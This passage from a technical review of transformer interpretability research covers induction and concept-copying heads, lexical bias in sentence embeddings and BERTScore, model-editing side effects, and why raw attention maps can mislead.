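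A head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the model's output, so several recent studies tested heads by disabling them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B and nine in OLMo 1B. Accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from 4% to zero in Pythia and from 1% to zero in OLMo, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. This would be expected if induction heads depend on the copied identity of the previous token, but both models rarely succeeded at the task even before any heads were disabled.

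Models also have more than one way to use a token's identity. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five strongest induction heads in several models. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement in prediction that the models gain from repetition, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 large. A small effect from disabling a few heads is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use token identity, because other heads may use it too. Feed-forward blocks can also be involved. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, disabling the feed-forward block in the top induction head's layer harmed copying more than disabling the head itself.

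Models that fill in masked tokens can copy from either side. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found both previous-token and next-token heads in the first layer of small masked diffusion models, which generate text by replacing masks. Disabling either kind made predictions depend more on the neighbour on the other side.

### Separate routes for tokens and concepts

A model can also copy a word by its meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues separated this from token-by-token copying in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their example, the prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing" (tokenized as "w", "ax" and "wing"), then a line break, the same random tokens and "w". An altered version replaces the whole first half with different random tokens, so there is nothing to copy.

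They took the output of one head in the intact run, at the position just before the second "w", and inserted it into the altered run. They then measured whether the probability of "ax" rose one position later. A head that copies only the next token would promote "w", so a head that also promotes "ax" probably carries the whole word. Averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 names with first two tokens $c_1$ and $c_2$, the *concept copying score* of a head is

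$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big(P(c_2\mid\text{altered run with the head's output inserted})-P(c_2\mid\text{altered run})\Big).$$

The *token copying score* uses random tokens instead and measures the rise in probability of the next token. The two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models, so few heads score high on both.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window", the first piece, and its concept heads attend to "ane", the last piece. Across heads, the token copying score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to a word's last token.

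Single heads had tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points, though this was about ten times the effect of the next strongest. Disabling whole groups of heads is a better test. Feucht and colleagues did this by replacing the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their average outputs on other text. They gave the model lists of ten words to copy, translate, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

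| Heads disabled | Copying random tokens | Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Concept heads | Unaffected | Gets worse | Unaffected |

The models can still copy English words after either intervention because either route can copy them. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly, changing "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same result. The models thus need token identity to reproduce exact wording, but they can preserve meaning without using it in this way.

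The separation was less clean in two of the models. Disabling concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens in OLMo-2-7b, and disabling token heads also harmed performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms in Pythia-6.9b. The team suggests that Pythia's routes may be partly fused because it trained on far less text than the other three models.

Token heads were scattered through the network but more common in late layers, whereas concept heads were concentrated somewhat before the middle. So attention heads do use some of the token identity that probes find in later layers.

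The weights of these heads show which parts of a hidden state they read. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* summed the combined value and output matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b, and did the same for the top 80 token heads. Multiplying a hidden state by the sum for concept heads, a "concept lens", raised accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47% to 80%. The sum for token heads, a "token lens", worked better for changes in a word's form. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of either lens did not reduce performance, so the heads seem to read meaning and written form from fairly small parts of the state.

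Retained identity can also cause errors. For example, if a text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", a model choosing the next pronoun for the technician may link "they" to the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or fall back on a stereotype about technicians. Replacing a whole hidden state can show where the model holds the information it uses to choose, but *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out that it doesn't identify which feature within the state matters.

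Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, therefore swapped only part of the state between two texts. Their method learns a rotation of the residual stream that gathers the relevant information into a few coordinates, swaps those coordinates and rotates the result back. On texts designed to isolate repetition of the latest pronoun, swapping the coordinates trained for repetition produced the predicted pronoun 70% to 89% of the time in six models. In two of those models, however, swapping the coordinates trained for the other two explanations produced it even more often, so the method does not fully separate the three explanations.

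Trinley and colleagues analyzed attention heads and concluded that correct binding and stereotypes share a concept-level route, while repeating the latest pronoun uses a more widely distributed token-level route. The two routes compete, and a model makes an error when it copies the wrong token.

### When shared words outweigh shared meaning

Applications that compare hidden states can also be sensitive to wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tested this with sets of three sentences. One set starts with "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building." The paraphrase says that the building contains the parked motorcycle, and the distractor changes only "inside" to "outside". Rizwan and colleagues turned each sentence into one vector, either by averaging its hidden states or by taking the last one, and scaled all vectors to the same length. If $a$, $p$ and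 $d$ are the vectors for the original, the paraphrase and the distractor, a layer succeeds when

$$\lVert a-p\rVert<\min\big(\lVert a-d\rVert,\ \lVert p-d\rVert\big).$$

Ordinary and instruction-tuned models failed in layers throughout the network. Later layers did better but still often failed on the harder sentences. Embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as "inside".

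The same weakness affects automatic scores for summaries. BERTScore matches each token's hidden state in one text with the most similar state in the other and averages the cosines. Rizwan and colleagues took 500 news articles with human-written summaries and had a language model write a distractor for each article that reused its words but conveyed none of its content. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as highly as the human-written summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

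This is a severe test of BERTScore because the distractor took its words from the article, and the summaries must have been scored against that article. The real summaries averaged only 0.65, but they would have scored 1 if compared with themselves. People more often use BERTScore to compare a new summary with a human one, and the failure rate there could be quite different.

A third experiment concerned *model editing*, which changes a model's weights to alter particular facts. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, then asked it about other subjects whose facts should have stayed the same. Even when the question asked for the same kind of fact in different words from the edit, the model's top answer changed in 49.3% of cases. Reusing the edit's wording raised this to 56.6%.

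These experiments vary the wording of the input, so they are good evidence that wording affects the results, but not that the cause is the token identity a linear probe recovers. In these tests, texts that shared words often also shared word order and sentence structure. The sentence comparisons failed most often around the middle of the network, where the token is hardest to decode linearly. If readable identity were the direct cause, one would expect fewer errors there. Rizwan and colleagues say that their probes do not establish a causal mechanism.

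The balance between wording and meaning may explain the mismatch. Suppose squared distance is the sum of a wording part and a meaning part.

| Layer | Distance to paraphrase | Distance to distractor | Nearer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 | Paraphrase |
| Middle | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Distractor |

The wording part halves in the middle layer, but the meaning part shrinks more, so the error appears just as the token becomes harder to read. This fits the finding that performance on several tasks about meaning also dips at mid-depth. A probe and a distance can also give different results because a probe can amplify directions that contribute little to distance.

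A causal test would remove the directions that encode written form and then repeat the sentence comparisons. The concept lens is a partial version of this test. It improved comparisons of meaning by keeping only what the concept heads read, which suggests that other information in the raw states, probably including written form, had interfered. But that experiment compared single words, not sentences, and used only one model.

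### What an attention map shows

An attention map labels each position with its input word and shows the weights between positions, so people read a large weight as "word A attends to word B". This is accurate in the first layer because no vector yet contains information from another word. In later layers, both vectors are mixtures, so people who read the map this way also assume that the query and key matched because of these two words and that the head copied information about word B.

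An induction head meets only the second condition. It attends from the second "dog" to the first "is" and copies "is", but the match depends on a record of "dog" that an earlier head stored at that position. A concept head is harder to interpret from an attention map, which would show attention to "ane" although the head carries the meaning of "windowpane". Linear probes also often fail to find the last token at the ends of such words.

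Although high identifiability makes the input word a reasonable label for a position, it doesn't show what an attention head took from that position. Brunner and colleagues accept that most of BERT's hidden states can be matched with their input tokens, but leave open whether that is enough to treat the state as the word. To test a particular head, one could replace the input word at that position, hold the attention weights fixed and measure how much the head's output changes. If the output barely changes, the head was taking something other than the word's identity.

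Attention weights have a separate problem that would remain even if every vector represented one unmixed word. If a head's transformed vectors at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. The first set puts most of the weight on the middle word and the second puts most of it on the outer two, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

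The proof by Brunner and colleagues shows why this happens in BERT's heads when a text is long enough. Let the rows of a matrix $T$ be the transformed vectors of all $n$ positions, so that a row of weights $a$ produces the output $aT$. Each head passes its vectors through 64 dimensions, so $T$ has rank at most 64. If $n$ exceeds 64, some non-zero rows $\tilde a$ satisfy $\tilde aT=0$, and adding one to $a$ doesn't change the output. The new weights must still sum to one, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero, which leaves at least $n-65$ independent choices. The new weights also can't be negative, but softmax makes every original weight positive, so adding a small enough multiple of $\tilde a$ keeps them positive. At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent ways to change a head's weights without changing its output.

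The model still computes one set of attention weights from its queries and keys. The proof means that the output doesn't determine those weights, and that part of the pattern on an attention map may have no effect on the output. The range of other weights that would give the same output can be very small when a head puts almost all its weight on one position, as a strong induction head does.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output. Their *effective attention* subtracts from $a$ its projection onto the set of all rows $\tilde a$ with $\tilde aT=0$. In the toy example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which again gives an output of 2. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at the separator marker, but effective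 attention does not. Raw and effective attention are perfectly correlated for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation falls as texts get longer.

However, effective attention depends on the vectors as well as the weights, and it spreads credit among positions whose vectors could stand in for one another, so it is not simply a corrected map. With the first set of weights in the toy example, a small change to the middle vector would pass into the output multiplied by the vector's raw weight of 0.6, not its effective weight of 0.29.
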